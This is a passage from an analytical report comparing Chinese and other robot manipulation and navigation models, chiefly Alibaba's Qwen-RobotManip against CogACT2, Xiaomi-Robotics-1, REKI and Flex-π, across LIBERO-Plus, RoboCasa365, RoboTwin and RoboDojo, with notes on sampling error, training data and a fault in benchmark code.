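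LingBot-VA scored 73.6% on LIBERO-Plus, 17.8 points below the Context variant. That result does not undermine Alibaba's larger claim, and it fits the Qwen team's argument that RoboTwin scores are a poor guide to how a model copes with change. But Alibaba's LIBERO-Plus table also had gaps, omitting ACoT-VLA and RLDX-1, which Marrie and colleagues list at 86.6% and 86.7%. Alibaba included RLDX-1 only on RoboCasa365. Adding it to the LIBERO-Plus table would cut the Context variant's lead from 6.6 points to 4.7.

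*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) lists LIBERO scores of 98.1% for Xiaomi's earlier model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, and 97.9% for UnifoLM-VLA-0, from the robot maker Unitree. The paper leaves both models out of its ranking because their evidence did not meet its rules. All six models in that comparison scored between 96.5% and 98.1%, another sign that LIBERO no longer distinguishes between good models.

The main comparison tables in *CogACT2* and in the paper by Marrie and colleagues list no models under the names of three other Chinese developers, ByteDance, Galbot and X Square. These companies may have published scores elsewhere.

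### RynnBrain

Alibaba has a third robotics group in its DAMO Academy, a research institute. DAMO's RynnBrain plans tasks and answers questions about images and space, much as DeepMind's ER models do. The table omits RynnBrain because it does not output movements.

*ACE-Brain-0.5* compares an eight-billion-parameter version of RynnBrain with ten other models made for robots. RynnBrain came first on VSI (71.0%), which asks spatial questions about videos, and on RoboSpatial (73.1%), which asks about positions from a robot's point of view.

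It also scored 46.8% on DeepMind's ERQA test, against 72.5% for ER 1.6 and 78.5% for ER 2. This is the most direct comparison between an Alibaba robot model and DeepMind's models, but it is rough because different laboratories ran the tests and DeepMind's models may be much larger.

RynnBrain-Nav, the navigation version of RynnBrain, followed directions successfully on 58.6% of R2R routes and 56.1% of RxR routes. Qwen-RobotNav's smaller model did better on both, even with a single camera.

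RynnBrain's clearest success in manipulation has come in another laboratory's model, CogACT2, which uses a two-billion-parameter RynnBrain to interpret images and instructions and adds its own network for movements. CogACT2, the strongest challenger to the Qwen team's model on LIBERO-Plus and RoboTwin, therefore contains an Alibaba model. ABot-M0, InternVLA-A1.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also start from Alibaba models, all from the Qwen family.

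### Papers that use Qwen-RobotManip as a baseline

At least four papers since June have compared a new model with Qwen-RobotManip. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) appeared in July and *Flex-π* (2026) in August, followed by a paper by Marrie and colleagues, who work in France, and by *CogACT2*.

| Paper | Test | Qwen score listed | Qwen's better variant | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, July | RoboCasa365 | 35.9 (base) | 35.9 | 57.4 |
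| *Flex-π*, August | LIBERO-Plus | 89.0 and 91.4 (both) | 91.4 | 88.6 |
| Marrie and colleagues, October | LIBERO-Plus | 89.0 (base) | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| | Clean2Rand Hard | 62.6 (base) | 69.4 | 48.7 |
| | RoboCasa365 | 35.9 (base) | 35.9 | 38.4 |
| *CogACT2*, November | LIBERO-Plus | 89.0 (base) | 91.4 | 94.6 |
| | RoboTwin Hard | 94.0 (Context) | 94.0 | 94.8 |
| | Clean2Rand Hard | 69.4 (Context) | 69.4 | 74.0 |

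Every listed score matches Alibaba's to the decimal because the papers quote Alibaba's results, so the match doesn't independently confirm those results. Marrie and colleagues noted in October that Qwen-RobotManip still had no public weights.

Marrie and colleagues write that their model, REKI, "scores highest on LIBERO-Plus" among the models they plot. REKI beats Qwen-RobotManip's base model, but the Context variant, which they leave out, scores one point higher than REKI. CogACT2 beats both Qwen-RobotManip variants on every test in the table.

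**Xiaomi-Robotics-1** has the largest lead. Its 21.5 points over Qwen-RobotManip on RoboCasa365 are more than 15 times the sampling error, and it leads on every part of the test:

| Model | Single skills | Multi-step tasks from training | New multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip | 68.6% | 20.1% | 14.9% |
| ABot-M0.5 | 75.9% | 38.3% | 2.7% |
| ABot-M0.6 | 79.4% | 48.3% | 7.9% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 80.2% | 57.1% | 32.1% |

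Amap's two models, ABot-M0.6 and ABot-M0.5, beat Qwen-RobotManip overall because they are much better at tasks they were trained on. On new multi-step tasks, Qwen-RobotManip succeeds almost twice as often as ABot-M0.6 and more than five times as often as ABot-M0.5. Only Xiaomi's model does better on these new tasks, with roughly 257 successes in 800 attempts, compared with 119 for Qwen-RobotManip.

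ABot-M0.5 has a higher total, but it also takes longer to choose movements because it predicts future video first. Marrie and colleagues measured 1.4 seconds for each chunk of movements on one Nvidia H100 processor, after optimising the code. ABot-M0 needed 0.046 seconds, about a thirtieth as long.

Xiaomi's advantage may come largely from data. People carrying handheld grippers with cameras recorded more than 100,000 hours of everyday tasks, with no robot involved. Xiaomi then trained the model on about 10,000 more hours, mostly from its own robots. Alibaba collected no new recordings and had under 8,000 hours from physical robots.

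In a smaller experiment, Xiaomi varied how much of a 20,000-hour set of handheld recordings the model learned from, then tested it on real robots in unfamiliar rooms. The success rate was 26% with none of the recordings, 53% with an eighth and 75% with all of them. This supports the data explanation, but Xiaomi did not repeat the experiment on RoboCasa365.

**CogACT2** reached its scores with about half as many parameters as Qwen-RobotManip. It learned from 9,844 hours of robot demonstrations, some video of human hands, and a new source called ImageAct, which makes training examples from still photographs. ImageAct's software estimates where an object is in three dimensions, draws a robot arm into the picture and calculates a path to the object. Instructions to approach a cup from the left or the right produce different paths. The software can check only the geometry, so these examples cannot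 teach a robot how a grasp feels or when an object will slip.

CogACT2 leads the Context variant by 3.2 points on LIBERO-Plus, about nine times the sampling error. It also leads by 0.8 points in RoboTwin's altered scenes, but that is less than twice the sampling error if both teams made the standard number of attempts.

**REKI** beats Qwen-RobotManip by 2.5 points on RoboCasa365, but a fine-tuning step can account for the lead. Flipping half of the fine-tuning examples left to right, with the movements flipped to match, added 4.9 points. Without this step, REKI would have scored about 33.5%, below Qwen-RobotManip.

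**Flex-π** comes close to the Qwen base model but does not beat it. The Flex-π paper also identifies a fault in the published LIBERO-Plus code. The code builds each instruction from the name of the test file, which adds stray labels about the camera or starting position in six of the seven kinds of disturbance. The Flex-π team corrected this in its own runs. If other laboratories used the code unchanged, their models received slightly garbled instructions, and gaps of a point or less mean little.

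These models also help test the Qwen team's argument that more robot data helps only once it shares a common movement format. CogACT2, like Qwen-RobotManip, describes movements from the camera's point of view. In its developers' tests, mixing in movements described from the robot's base lowered performance after fine-tuning, which is good independent evidence for a consistent format. Xiaomi also uses one format throughout but measures movements from the gripper's current position, so the camera's viewpoint is not essential. REKI keeps each collection's original format and still does well on LIBERO-Plus, though it falls far behind Qwen-RobotManip in Clean2Rand's hardest setting.

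### A newer test without Qwen-RobotManip

Several Chinese labs have also published results on RoboDojo, a harder simulated benchmark with more than 40 tasks. It covers precision, long tasks, memory, open-ended instructions, and changes in objects and layout.

| Model | Success rate | Process score |
|---|---|---|
| VPP2 | 32.3% | 39.3 |
| CogACT2 | 26.5% | 32.2 |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.9% | 30.8 |
| DM0.5 (Dexmal) | 19.3% | 24.9 |
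| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 13.9% | 20.1 |
| Hy-Embodied-0.5 (Tencent) | 8.8% | 13.1 |
| π0.5 | 6.9% | 11.4 |

Xiaomi's headline figure of 20.07 is a process score, so it isn't comparable to another model's success rate. Results also depend heavily on the test. Tencent's model scored about 90% on RoboTwin, only five points below CogACT2, but succeeded a third as often as CogACT2 on RoboDojo.

Neither *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* nor *CogACT2* gives a RoboDojo score for Qwen-RobotManip.
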